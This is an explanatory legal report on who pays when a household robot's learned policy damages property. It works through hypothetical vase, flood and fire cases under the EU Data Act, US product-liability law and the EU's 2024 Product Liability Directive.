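- The Act excludes information that a company derives with complex proprietary algorithms. This probably covers failure scores and the policy's internal numbers, and the maker could argue about motor commands. The right to data doesn't include the policy itself, so the owner may get every image and still be unable to rerun the robot's decision.
- The Act doesn't require a robot to store data. If the robot processes images internally and neither stores nor sends them, there may be nothing to request. Video of a remote session does leave the robot, but the company need not keep it forever.
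- The right belongs to the user, who owns or rents the robot or receives a related service. A neighbour with a wet ceiling isn't a user. The owner can, however, tell the company to send the data to someone else, such as an engineer, subject to privacy rules if other people appear in it.
- A company can withhold trade secrets if the user won't agree to protect them. In exceptional cases it can refuse outright, if it demonstrates that disclosure is highly likely to cause serious economic damage. It must give reasons in writing and notify the national authority, and the user can complain there or go to court.

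The rules on refusal may change. A 2026 note from the Council of the EU lists them as an open issue in talks on amending the Act, and Germany, France, Italy and several other countries want stronger protection for trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* cautions that the Council's compromise text may still change.

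### The neighbour's ceiling, with complete logs

In the hypothetical flood from the first section, the robot rinsed a pan and left the tap running. The water would normally go down the drain, so an investigator has to explain both why the tap stayed on and why the sink didn't empty.

Suppose the owner went out at 1:30 p.m., came back at 4:00 and followed all six steps. The first camera image of the chore shows a plug already in the drain. The robot turned on the tap at 2:02 and put the pan in the rack at 2:05. It marked the chore complete at 2:06, though the last image shows the water still running. At 6 litres a minute, the 30-litre sink was full by 2:07, and nearly 680 litres had run onto the floor by 4:00.

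The session records show no operator, and the access records list only the owner's phone. The software matches the maker's copy. The hand followed its commands throughout and passes a test, so a hardware fault is very unlikely.

An engineer now gives the same software version the image from 2:05 200 times, with fresh random numbers each time. In 50 of the 200 runs, the hand moves to its resting position instead of towards the tap. With the version from before the previous day's update, this happens in only 4 of 200. The camera would have seen something different after the next movement, so the test covers only that movement, which is the one that mattered.

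The robot left the tap on through a learned action, and the sink overflowed because the household had left a plug in the drain. The update had made that action much more likely. Whether leaving the plug in was careless is a separate question.

### The same ceiling, without logs

Now suppose the owner mopped up before taking any photographs, and the robot updated itself overnight. The maker has kept no video and doesn't answer the question about operators. The robot still almost certainly turned on the tap, because the water meter shows a steady flow from 2:02 to 4:00, the smart lock shows that nobody came in during that time, and a clean pan is in the rack.

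The rest is much less certain. The robot's hand closed the tap in all 50 tests, but a fault that occurs up to about 6 percent of the time could still not show up in that many tests. The tests also use the new software, so they are weak evidence about the old policy. The owner remembers leaving the drain open, but the robot could have put the plug in, and nobody can check after the mopping.

The evidence would show that the robot left the tap running, but not why. The policy, an operator, an intruder or a temporary hardware fault could have caused this. The neighbour's claim may still succeed without a more specific finding. If one company built the robot, trained the policy and employed the operator, three of the four possible causes involve that company. Some courts can also order a maker to disclose records, presume a defect if it doesn't, or infer a defect from the malfunction.

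## Claiming under United States law

A household that wants a robot's maker to pay for a broken vase, a flood or a fire will usually rely on product liability, which is mostly state law. The claimant has to show that the robot is a product, that it had a defect, that the defect caused the loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. Courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Each state's courts can adopt all, part or none of it.

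### Is the software a product?

Section 19 of the Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. NEO easily fits this definition. A robot supplied under the $499 subscription is probably covered too, because section 20 treats companies that lease out products much like sellers. A court is unlikely to separate the robot from the control policy that moves its arms, just as it wouldn't separate a car's brakes from the software that applies them.

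The question is harder if the claimant sues a separate company that trained the policy, perhaps because the robot's maker is bankrupt. According to Reed Smith's *Courts redefining software as product generates new risks*, courts traditionally regarded software as intangible, often licensed rather than sold, and closer to a service than a product. Some courts have since changed their approach. In a 2023 ruling on social media, a federal court in California compared each allegedly defective function with a physical product and let the design claims continue. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) reports that a court used a similar method in 2024 for safety features in Uber's app.

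The best-known AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss her design-defect claim, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that the court rejected a blanket argument that software can't be a product. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the chatbot was defective. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since settled. The court's reasoning should still help someone who sues the developer of a robot policy. A developer whose robot arm knocked over a vase would also find it harder than a chatbot company to argue that its product is speech.

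Product liability doesn't usually cover services. If a remote operator broke the vase, the claimant would argue that the operator was negligent, and the operator's employer would normally have to pay. The same applies to a hired robot cleaner, which the customer neither buys nor leases. The San Francisco host who is suing The Bot Company didn't buy its robot either, and the company was apparently still developing it. A claim for negligence or breach of the rental terms would suit his case better than one for strict product liability.

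### Three kinds of defect

Section 2 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook, defines three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. Its design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. Inadequate instructions or warnings can also make a product defective.

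A badly made battery cell is a manufacturing defect, and a corrupted copy of the robot's control software presumably is too. But if the software matches the maker's copy and the hardware works, the robot is what its maker designed, however badly it behaves. Most claims for losses caused by a learned action will therefore have to allege defective design or inadequate warnings.

A claimant could try to avoid this by arguing that the maker intended the robot not to break vases, so every broken vase is a departure from the intended design. But then a maker that wrote "avoid fragile objects" into its specification would be liable for every failure, while one that wrote nothing might escape liability. Mark Geistfeld is a New York University law professor who works on the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project, described below. In an article summarized on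 the project's page, he traces the problem to the Restatement's focus on what the maker intended. He would ask instead whether the product was more dangerous than consumers expected.

Ian Stewart, a product-liability litigator writing for CLM, an association of claims professionals, says warning claims may be the easiest to bring. He puts NEO's autonomy at roughly 60 to 70 percent, with a remote operator doing the rest, and asks whether buyers are adequately warned. A warning claim over the vase would be weak, because most people can see that a moving arm might hit a vase, and the owner would also have to show that they would have moved it if warned. A claim over the flood could be stronger, because 1X's launch announcement invites owners to go out while the robot works. If 1X knew that the robot sometimes left taps running, it would have difficulty defending that invitation without a warning.

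### Inferring a defect from the accident

Section 3 of the Restatement helps claimants who can't say exactly what went wrong. A court may infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not caused solely by something else. In *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck* (2003), New York's highest court let a jury consider whether a refrigerator had started a fatal house fire. The family had not identified a specific fault in the refrigerator, but its experts had given reasons to rule out the stove, which the defendants blamed.

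A robot that catches fire on its charger is a good candidate for this inference. A recall may strengthen the case by helping to show that the product was already defective when it left the maker, as White and Williams' *BISSELL Recalls Cordless Multi-Surface Wet Dry Vacuums Due to Fire Hazard* advises insurers.

The outcome is less certain for the flood without logs. Most people would suspect a defect if a dishwasher kept running water onto the floor, and a court might reason the same way about a robot. But the flood could also have been caused by an operator's mistake, which is not a product defect, so the neighbour should also claim negligence. The inference of a defect is weakest for the vase, because a robot could knock one over without being defective, just as people do.

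Judges may still want expert evidence when the machine is complicated. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010), a patient blamed his injuries on a surgical robot that had displayed error messages during his operation. He offered no expert evidence of a defect, and a federal appeals court upheld judgment for the manufacturer. A surgeon controlled that robot, so the case applies only by analogy to robots controlled by learned policies.

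Software updates cause another problem, because liability under the Restatement depends on whether the defect existed when the maker sold or distributed the product. In the flood example, the robot rarely left the tap on until the maker updated its software the day before the flood. The maker could argue that the robot was sound when it was sold. The neighbour could reply that the maker distributed the faulty version in the update. The neighbour's argument seems better, but the neighbour would be wise to also claim that the maker was negligent in testing and releasing the update.

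### Judging the design

States use two main tests for a design defect, sometimes together. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if its risk outweighs the cost of making it safer and any resulting loss of performance.

The first test favours the vase's owner, because someone who buys a robot to clear tables expects it to leave the vase standing. The maker could reply that buyers know these early robots are clumsy, especially if the sales page says so, or that the owner left the vase on the edge. It might also argue that ordinary consumers have no fixed expectations of a neural network. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to accidents that people can judge from everyday experience. But a jury can probably judge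 how carefully a robot should clear a table without knowing how its software works.

The risk-utility test needs numbers. Let *N* be the number of chores a robot does in its lifetime, *p*₀ and *p*₁ the chances of a breakage per chore with the present and the alternative design, and *L* the average loss. The alternative is worthwhile if

$$N(p_0-p_1)L > C+U$$

where *C* is its extra cost per robot and *U* is the value of any usefulness the robot loses.

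Suppose a robot does two chores a day for five years, or 3,650 chores, and breaks something worth $50 once in every 1,000. It will do about $183 of damage. A more careful policy that prevents 80 percent of this saves $146 per robot. Developing that policy for $1 million and spreading the cost over 10,000 robots adds $100 to each, which leaves $46 to cover any loss of usefulness. If each chore takes ten seconds longer, the delay totals about ten hours over five years, and few owners who are out of the house would mind. But if the robot breaks something only once in 10,000 chores, the policy saves less than $15 per robot, and the maker wins the argument that it isn't worth the cost.

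The result therefore depends on a breakage rate that probably only the maker knows, so it matters who has the burden of proof. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court let claimants use either test. It also held that once a claimant shows that the design caused the harm, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Pennsylvania also allows either test but leaves the burden on the claimant. Its Supreme Court explained this in *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), a case about a house fire after lightning damaged a gas pipe. The court declined to adopt the Third Restatement, although some of the Restatement's principles influenced it.

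Most states lean towards the risk-utility test, and many expect the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. Henderson and Twerski, who helped write this requirement as the Restatement's chief drafters, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*. They argue that it was already the majority position and that consumer expectations can't work as a test on their own. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the claimant must show that the alternative exists and is better, but doesn't have to build it.

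### Could a more careful policy be the alternative?

The owner of the vase could propose, as an alternative design, the same robot with a policy trained to avoid disturbing objects, perhaps by penalising it whenever it moves something it should have left alone. A later section covers how well this works. The owner would need to show that the method was available when the maker released the robot, that it would probably have saved the vase, and that the robot would still have been a reasonable product.

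If the camera images survive, an expert could run both policies on them many times. Suppose the present policy hits the vase in 30 of 200 runs and the alternative in 2. That would be good evidence for this vase, but the maker would have several answers:

- The method had worked only in laboratories, with a few objects on a clean table.
- A policy that avoids touching things may stop in front of a cluttered table and leave the chore undone.
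- It may knock over fewer vases but drop more plates. A design that replaces one danger with another just as serious is not a reasonable alternative.
- A learned policy has no vase-avoiding part to swap in. Retraining changes all its behaviour, so the claimant is really proposing a different and untested robot.

The last answer is the hardest to rebut from outside the company. The first two depend on when the maker released the robot and how it performs, and the maker's own tests may contradict them. Older versions of the robot may also be useful evidence. In the flood example, the version before the update was far less likely to ignore the running tap, so the neighbour would have an alternative design that the maker had already built, tested and shipped. The maker would then have to explain what improvement justified a much higher risk of flooding.

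The alternative design often doesn't need to change the policy. Ordinary code could stop the robot from marking a chore complete while water is running, or slow the arm near anything it has no instruction to touch. These rules only work if the robot notices the running water or the object. But they are cheap to add and easy for a jury to understand, and they leave the policy's other behaviour largely unchanged. In most cases, a claimant would do better to propose such a rule than to argue about training.

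Stewart raises the further difficulty that if a robot's network keeps modifying itself after purchase, it is unclear which "design" the claimant is challenging. This would be a serious problem for a robot that learned separately in every home. But if the parameters change only when the maker sends an update, each version is a fixed design that an expert can test.

### Which losses count

An owner who proves that a robot was defective can bring a product liability claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for damage to other property. Under the economic loss rule, damage to the robot itself is a matter for contract law. In the leading case, *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), faulty turbines on oil tankers had damaged only themselves, so the US Supreme Court limited the ships' operators to their contract remedies. The decision concerned maritime law, but most states have a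 similar rule.

In the hypothetical fire, the owner can therefore recover in tort for damage to the house and its contents, but has to rely on the warranty or the sales contract for the loss of the robot itself.

What counts as other property can change if the owner adds something later. In *Saratoga Fishing v. J.M. Martinac* (1997), a fishing boat caught fire and sank, and the Supreme Court held that equipment added by its first buyer was other property. By the same reasoning, if a replacement battery the owner bought from another company set fire to the robot, the robot would probably be other property in a claim against the battery's maker.

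Owners usually receive no compensation for a disturbance that causes no injury or property damage. For example, if a robot moves every plate to the wrong cupboard, the owner usually cannot claim for the two hours spent putting them back.

### Claims against the owner

The neighbour with the wet ceiling can sue the maker even though they didn't buy the robot, because strict product liability also protects bystanders. They can also sue the owner for negligence.

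An owner who went out while the robot washed a pan, with a plug left in the drain, looks careless if the manual said to stay at home or if the robot had left a tap running the week before. If the robot had never left a tap running and the maker encouraged people to go out, the owner has a good defence. Owners don't automatically have to pay for a robot's mistakes as employers do for a cleaner's. In *Legal Issues with Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Samir Chopra predicted that the law would move towards treating owners like employers as robots became more autonomous, but no American court appears to have done this for a household robot.

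A jury may divide the blame. If it assigned 70 percent of the $6,000 loss to the maker and 30 percent to the owner, many states would let the neighbour collect only $4,200 from the maker and $1,800 from the owner. Other states would, in some circumstances, let the neighbour collect the full $6,000 from either one, which helps if the other can't pay.

It is also possible that nobody has to pay, because the owner was careful and the robot made a rare mistake that no reasonable design would have prevented. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework when reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to others. Strict product liability doesn't fully solve this problem, because it still requires a defect.

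### Small-claims court

Hiring a robotics expert makes little sense for a claim over a $200 vase, because the first hour or two could cost more than the vase did. Small-claims courts are the practical alternative. They have low fees and simple procedures, and some, including California's, generally don't allow lawyers to represent people at the hearing. The maximum claim varies by state. In California it is $12,500 for an individual, which would just cover the host's claim against The Bot Company.

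The owner should bring the records saved after the accident and proof of the vase's value. Courts often award the market value of a used item, which may be less than the price of a new one. The simplest argument is that an ordinary buyer would not expect a robot to knock over a vase while clearing a table. A judge may accept that without expert testimony, but a maker that sends a representative to the hearing can still ask for proof of a defect. The contract may also limit the claim, as a later section explains.

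Small-claims judgments don't set precedents, and courts rarely publish them. A maker could lose fifty such cases without any other owner finding out.

### No decided case on a learned household robot

No American court appears to have published a decision on whether a household robot's learned policy was defective, though there could be a settlement or small-claims judgment that nobody outside the case knows about. Stewart expects the first serious injury lawsuit over a home robot to resemble the early cases about Tesla's Autopilot, with disputes over who controls the data and whether the user was supervising.

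In the closest property case, Homesite Insurance sued Wyze Labs, which sells robot vacuums, in 2024 over a house fire in Toms River, New Jersey. PropertyCasualty360's *Insurer files product liability suit after robo-vacuum allegedly ignites house* (2024) reports that Homesite had paid the homeowners $691,305.12 and that the vacuum allegedly jammed while running in the front foyer. The suit is a subrogation claim, in which an insurer tries to recover what it paid from the party it considers responsible. There seems to be no published ruling on whether the vacuum was defective. Insurers may well bring the first important cases about learned robots too, because the cost of hiring experts is justified for a large fire but not for a broken vase.

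### Bills in Congress and the states

Early proposals aimed to protect robot makers. In *Robotics & The Law* (2009), Calo argued that makers should be immune from some claims over what people chose to do with a versatile robot. He modeled this on the law that shields websites from liability for much of what their users post. He did not want immunity for every accident, and noted that a robot hitting an object is more serious than a word processor losing a document.

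Several recent bills would instead make it easier to sue. The most relevant is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would create a federal claim for harm from AI systems, including those built into hardware, and would cover damage to other property. Its definition of design includes the choice of training data and unexpected behaviours that appear in the product, so a maker would have difficulty arguing that nobody had designed the movement that caused the damage.

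The bill requires a claimant who alleges careless design to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the product's design is manifestly unreasonable. It doesn't state that requirement for its separate strict-liability claim, which might therefore be easier for the owner of the vase to prove. A court could still apply the requirement to that claim too.

The bill could hurt owners because it defines a "deployer" broadly enough to include someone who uses a robot at home. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer. A neighbour could then ask the owner to pay for a bankrupt start-up's defective design, even if the owner had been careful. Congress could easily exempt households, and it should if it takes up the bill. There is little sign so far that it will, as wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* page lists nothing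 after the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee.

The newer proposals mostly respond to AI agents that hack computers. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators liable for such attacks. The bill might apply if an AI agent hacked a household robot, but not if the robot simply broke a vase. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan presented a draft called the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A neighbour is a third party, but it is unclear whether the draft would cover a robot's movements.

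Other drafts in Congress could reduce claimants' rights. A bipartisan House draft from June would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies but also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Ordinary product liability, the main claim described in this section, would survive if Congress blocked only laws written specifically for AI, but a broader override could remove it.

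None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. States have been more active, and 38 of them enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. But these measures cover many subjects, and the liability proposals often concern chatbots. For example, EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a bill that would impose strict liability on chatbot providers.

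### The American Law Institute's AI project

In October 2024, the American Law Institute approved a project on AI liability that covers both injuries and property damage. The project will produce principles, which recommend rules to courts and legislatures, because there are still too few decisions to summarise in a restatement. *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists judges, academics and claimants' lawyers among the project's advisers, as well as staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

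Judges can't rely on the principles yet. The American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026) lists the drafts that members voted on at their May meeting, and none concerned AI. Only members and project participants can access the working drafts.

The project's reporters will have to consider whether claimants should need to prove a defect at all. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers at a Senate hearing in September 2026. If that meant liability without a defect, the maker would pay for the vase whenever the robot caused the breakage, and nobody would have to argue about alternative designs. Geistfeld warns that expanding liability in this way would substantially raise the cost of compensating people through insurance. For cheap breakages, the savings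 on experts and lawyers could easily outweigh that cost. It is less clear that they would for house fires, because homeowners usually have insurance already and the maker would have to buy cover for the same loss.

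## Claiming in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and China

Claiming for property that a robot damages will become easier in the European Union on December 9, 2026, when *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product-liability rules from 1985. Like American strict liability, the new law requires a defect but not carelessness. It expressly covers software, makes companies responsible for their updates, and lists situations in which courts must presume a defect. No court has applied it yet, so any account of how it will apply to household robots is partly a prediction.

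A directive is an instruction to national parliaments, and claimants rely on the national laws that carry it out. Those laws should be nearly identical, because Article 3 bars countries from giving consumers more or less protection unless the text allows it. Courts will also look at the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the directive, which contain most of the examples but aren't binding. The recitals appear in the directive's September 2024 text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

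### Old robots and new ones

The new rules cover products that a company first supplies in the EU after December 8, 2026. EU guidance on product rules generally applies such dates to each item, not to the model. Two identical robots could therefore fall under different rules if the importer supplied one by that date and the other later.

Older robots stay under the 1985 rules, which exclude property damage worth less than €500. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) lists this exclusion among the old law's failings. Some countries, including Austria according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), also subtract €500 from larger claims. If the three invented losses are read in euros, the owner of the €200 vase would get nothing in Austria, and the neighbour with the €6,000 ceiling would get €5,500. These rules also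 cover the humanoid that broke cups and wine glasses in Vienna.

The owner of an older robot can still claim for a small loss, either under the sales contract or by suing for negligence. German courts have made negligence claims easier since 1968 by often requiring the maker to prove that it was not at fault.

The official text of the new law contains no minimum, although some websites give a €1,000 threshold. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* confirms that the €500 threshold is removed.

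An update can bring an old robot under the new rules if the update counts as a "substantial modification". Unless product-safety law sets its own test, this means a change that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee and that creates or increases a danger. An update that enabled a laundry robot to cook on a gas hob would probably qualify, but one that slightly improved how it folds shirts would not.

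### Software and remote operators

Article 4 defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software. Under recital 13, software counts as a product whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. A household can therefore claim against the company that trained the robot's policy without having to argue, as an American claimant would, that software is a product.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But if a robot maker builds such software into its product, recital 15 makes the maker liable for the software's faults.

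Remote operators are a harder case because the Directive does not cover services as such. It does treat a "related service" as part of the product, meaning a digital service, such as a voice assistant, that the product needs for one of its functions. The system that connects NEO to a remote operator arguably qualifies, because NEO can't do some chores without it. If delayed video made the operator hit the vase, the owner could argue that the system was defective. The owner would probably have to prove negligence if the video was fine and the operator was clumsy.

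Recital 17 says that a product that relies on the internet may also be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection fails, as a robot would if it dropped a full pan whenever the Wi-Fi went down.

### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim. If water damages a housing company's ceiling and the sofa of the tenant below, the tenant can claim for the sofa, but the company has to rely on another part of national law.

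Article 6 covers damage to any property except the defective product itself and things used exclusively for professional purposes, so a laptop used for both work and films is covered. The rule for data is stricter, because recital 22 excludes data with any professional use. If the robot spills water on that laptop, the owner can claim for the laptop and the lost family photos, but not for the client files.

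The robot is also excluded if its built-in battery destroys it. If the owner had fitted another company's battery without the robot maker's consent, the robot would count as other property in a claim against the battery company, much as it probably would in the United States.

Someone who can claim for property damage can also claim for the material losses that follow from it, such as a hotel bill while a wet ceiling dries. As in the United States, a disturbance that causes no damage doesn't qualify.

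### What makes a robot defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard, which resembles the American consumer-expectations test, is what the public at large may expect, so a buyer's unusually high expectations don't count. The claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design, although evidence that the maker ignored a cheap fix would help. A later section covers which safety rules protect property.

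Recital 30 distinguishes safety from fitness for use. If a robot leaves crumbs on the table, its poor cleaning is a matter for the sales contract. But the robot may be unsafe if it breaks a vase while cleaning, because the law protects property as well as people.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to recital 32, a company that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A maker is therefore unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that nobody programmed the robot's arm to hit a vase.

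A maker also can't rely on a warning that the robot "may knock over fragile objects", because under Recital 31 warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Warnings and advertising, such as 1X's invitation to go out while the robot works, may still affect what the public expects.

Under Recital 30, a court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This applies to a bad batch of batteries, and a claimant could argue that it also applies to every robot running the same version of a policy, since the copies are identical. If courts agreed, one successful claim would help everyone else whose robot had that version.

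### Whom to claim against

The robot's maker is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component. If the maker is outside the EU, the importer and the maker's authorised representative are also liable under Article 8. If neither is based in the EU, the claimant can claim against a fulfilment company, which handles at least two of storage, packing, addressing and dispatch. When the claimant can't identify any of these companies, the shop becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within one month. An online marketplace can become liable in the same way, but only if an average consumer would think it was supplying the robot.

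These rules matter for household robots because many of the makers are Chinese or American. But they leave a gap for someone who orders directly from a foreign website and receives the robot by ordinary parcel delivery, since parcel carriers don't count as fulfilment companies. That buyer may only be able to sue a company on another continent.

If several companies are liable, the claimant can collect the full amount from any of them, so a household doesn't have to work out whether the robot's control policy or its body contributed more to the damage.

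### Getting the maker's records

Article 9 lets a claimant ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The claimant must first start a case and present enough facts to make the claim plausible. For the flood, the water-meter readings and a photograph of the running tap should be enough. Unlike the Data Act, this rule is open to a neighbour who has never used the robot, and it isn't limited to data the robot generated.

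The court can order only what is necessary and proportionate, and it can restrict who sees trade secrets. Under Recital 42, the maker may have to compile a new document from existing records, such as a table of reported breakages by software version. The maker probably doesn't have to run the old policy 200 more times, because that would be a new experiment. The maker can also ask for evidence from the claimant, including doorbell videos.

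Countries are applying the Article 9 disclosure rules differently. Inside Privacy reports that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order newly compiled documents, while Finland's limits such orders to how a company presents existing evidence and rules out fines. Even without fines, makers have a strong reason to cooperate, because a court must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose what Article 9 requires.

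This doesn't help much if the maker never recorded anything, because a court can't order it to disclose evidence it doesn't have. Recital 46 partly addresses this problem. If a law requires a product to log its operation and the product can't, the court should presume a defect.

### Is a broken vase an obvious malfunction?

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But Article 10 requires courts to presume a defect if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. The maker can then try to disprove the defect.

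The owner of the vase can argue that the company sold the robot to clear tables, that the robot was clearing a table, and that breaking the vase was not part of the job. Most people watching a video of the accident would say that something had gone wrong.

The maker can point to the example in recital 46, a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The recital says proof is unnecessary in such a case because nobody disputes the defect. A good robot might still knock over a vase occasionally, as careful people do, whereas a sound bottle doesn't explode. The word "malfunction" also suggests a departure from the way a product normally works, and a policy that hits one vase in every 10,000 chores both in the laboratory and at home is working as it normally does.

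Suppose 10,000 robots each do two chores a day. If they break something once in every 10,000 chores, there will be about two breakages a day across all the homes, but only one per household about every 14 years. That is probably better than most people manage. If they break something once in every 100 chores, each household will have a breakage about every 50 days, which few people would accept. A photograph of one broken vase can't establish which rate applies.

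The maker therefore has the better argument when the only evidence is one broken vase that stood near the edge of a table. The owner's case is much stronger if the vase stood in plain view in the middle of the table and the arm swept straight through it, or if the robot broke three things in a week. In either case, a judge could reasonably find an obvious malfunction without expert evidence.

The result may also depend on the country. Jones Day notes that the Directive does not define the term, and that Sweden's draft law appears to allow the presumption even when the maker disputes the malfunction. That would help the owner of the vase, but it is hard to reconcile with the recital's example, in which nobody disputes the defect.

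Article 10 offers a second route when proving a defect is excessively difficult despite disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and says that claimants needn't explain how an AI system works. The owner still needs some evidence, and the best would be the maker's own breakage rate, which the owner can request under Article 9. A high rate would support the claim. If the court orders the maker to disclose figures it has and the maker fails to do so, the court must presume the defect.

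For a €200 vase, even this may be too much work. If the company is in another EU country, the European Small Claims Procedure handles claims of up to €5,000, mostly in writing and without a lawyer. (Denmark does not take part.)

### The maker's defences

A maker can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a related service or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided the cause is within the maker's control. The ability to send updates counts as control. The maker of the robot that caused the flood therefore couldn't escape liability by arguing that the robot was sound until the previous day's update, though it could try that argument in an American court.

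Under Article 13, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the claimant's own fault contributed to the loss. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who carelessly fails to install an update that would have prevented the loss. An owner who has paused updates to preserve evidence therefore shouldn't use the robot until updates resume.

The development-risk defence protects a maker if even the most advanced accessible scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What the company itself knew doesn't matter. The defence would fail for the flood, because an engineer found the fault by running the policy 200 times. It would probably also fail for an arrangement of objects that nobody had ever tested, because engineers already know that learned policies make mistakes in unfamiliar scenes. Germany's highest civil court took a similar approach in 1995 to a bottle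 of mineral water that exploded. The company said that it couldn't have found the tiny crack in that bottle, but the court rejected the defence because bottlers already knew about the danger.

Countries can keep existing laws that deny this defence. Inside Privacy lists nine that are keeping the defence in their laws or drafts: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Finland's draft omits it, as its present law does. Some countries that keep the defence make exceptions. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes exceptions for medicines in Hungary and genetic engineering in Germany, but neither concerns robots.

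A country could also abolish the defence only for household robots. It would need to show that this was proportionate and served a public interest such as public health or security, which would be easier to argue for robots that injure people than for robots that only damage property.

Article 15 stops the maker from using a contract to exclude or limit this kind of claim. The claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the company first supplied the robot.

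### The flood and the fire

The neighbour with the wet ceiling has a better case than the owner of the vase, because the robot marked the chore complete with the tap still running. That looks like an obvious malfunction, and an overflow is the typical result.

If the maker blamed the plug in the drain, the neighbour could reply that people often leave plugs in sinks and that, under recital 31, foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. The plug also wouldn't reduce the neighbour's compensation, because the owner is a third party in the neighbour's claim, and under Article 13 a third party's conduct does not reduce the maker's liability. The neighbour could collect the full €6,000 from the maker, whereas many American states would allow only the maker's share. The maker may then be able to recover part of the €6,000 from the owner under national law. If the owner claimed for their own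 ruined floor, the plug could reduce their compensation.

The neighbour still has a reasonably good case without the robot's logs, because the presumption can apply without an explanation of why the tap stayed on. The maker could try to rebut the presumption by proving that an operator made the mistake. Proving that a hacker was responsible would help less, because the maker still has to pay in full if the hacker used a security weakness that made the robot defective.

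The €760,000 fire is the easiest of the three to claim for if it started in the battery while the robot was charging. A battery that catches fire in normal use closely resembles the exploding bottle. The claimant still has to prove that the fire began in the robot, which may require an investigator. Article 5 lets an insurer that has paid for the damage to the house bring the claim, and recital 56 rules out financial caps on liability.

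A claim over a fire like the two in Tokyo, where a robot vacuum moved a heater, would be harder to win. The vacuum might pass every test afterwards, and the court would have to decide how safely the public may expect it to operate around heaters. Robots with arms would raise the same question in more situations.

### Which countries are ready

In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries with finished laws: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German parliament has since passed its law, in October, and that it applies from December 9. The Netherlands and Slovakia also had bills in parliament and may have passed them since.

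Other member states will be late. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill on November 19, with a vote due on November 25, but the proposed start date is January 1, 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). In Austria, Januschewsky wrote on December 4 that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Reed Smith found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

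Claimants can lose money if a country is late in passing the law that implements the directive, because a directive doesn't by itself give one private party rights against another. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't ignore a clear rule such as Austria's €500 deduction. An Austrian whose robot, bought in mid-December, breaks a €200 vase could therefore still get nothing, depending on how the eventual law treats robots sold before it passes. In theory the owner could sue the state for the delay, but the claim would be too small to justify a lawsuit.

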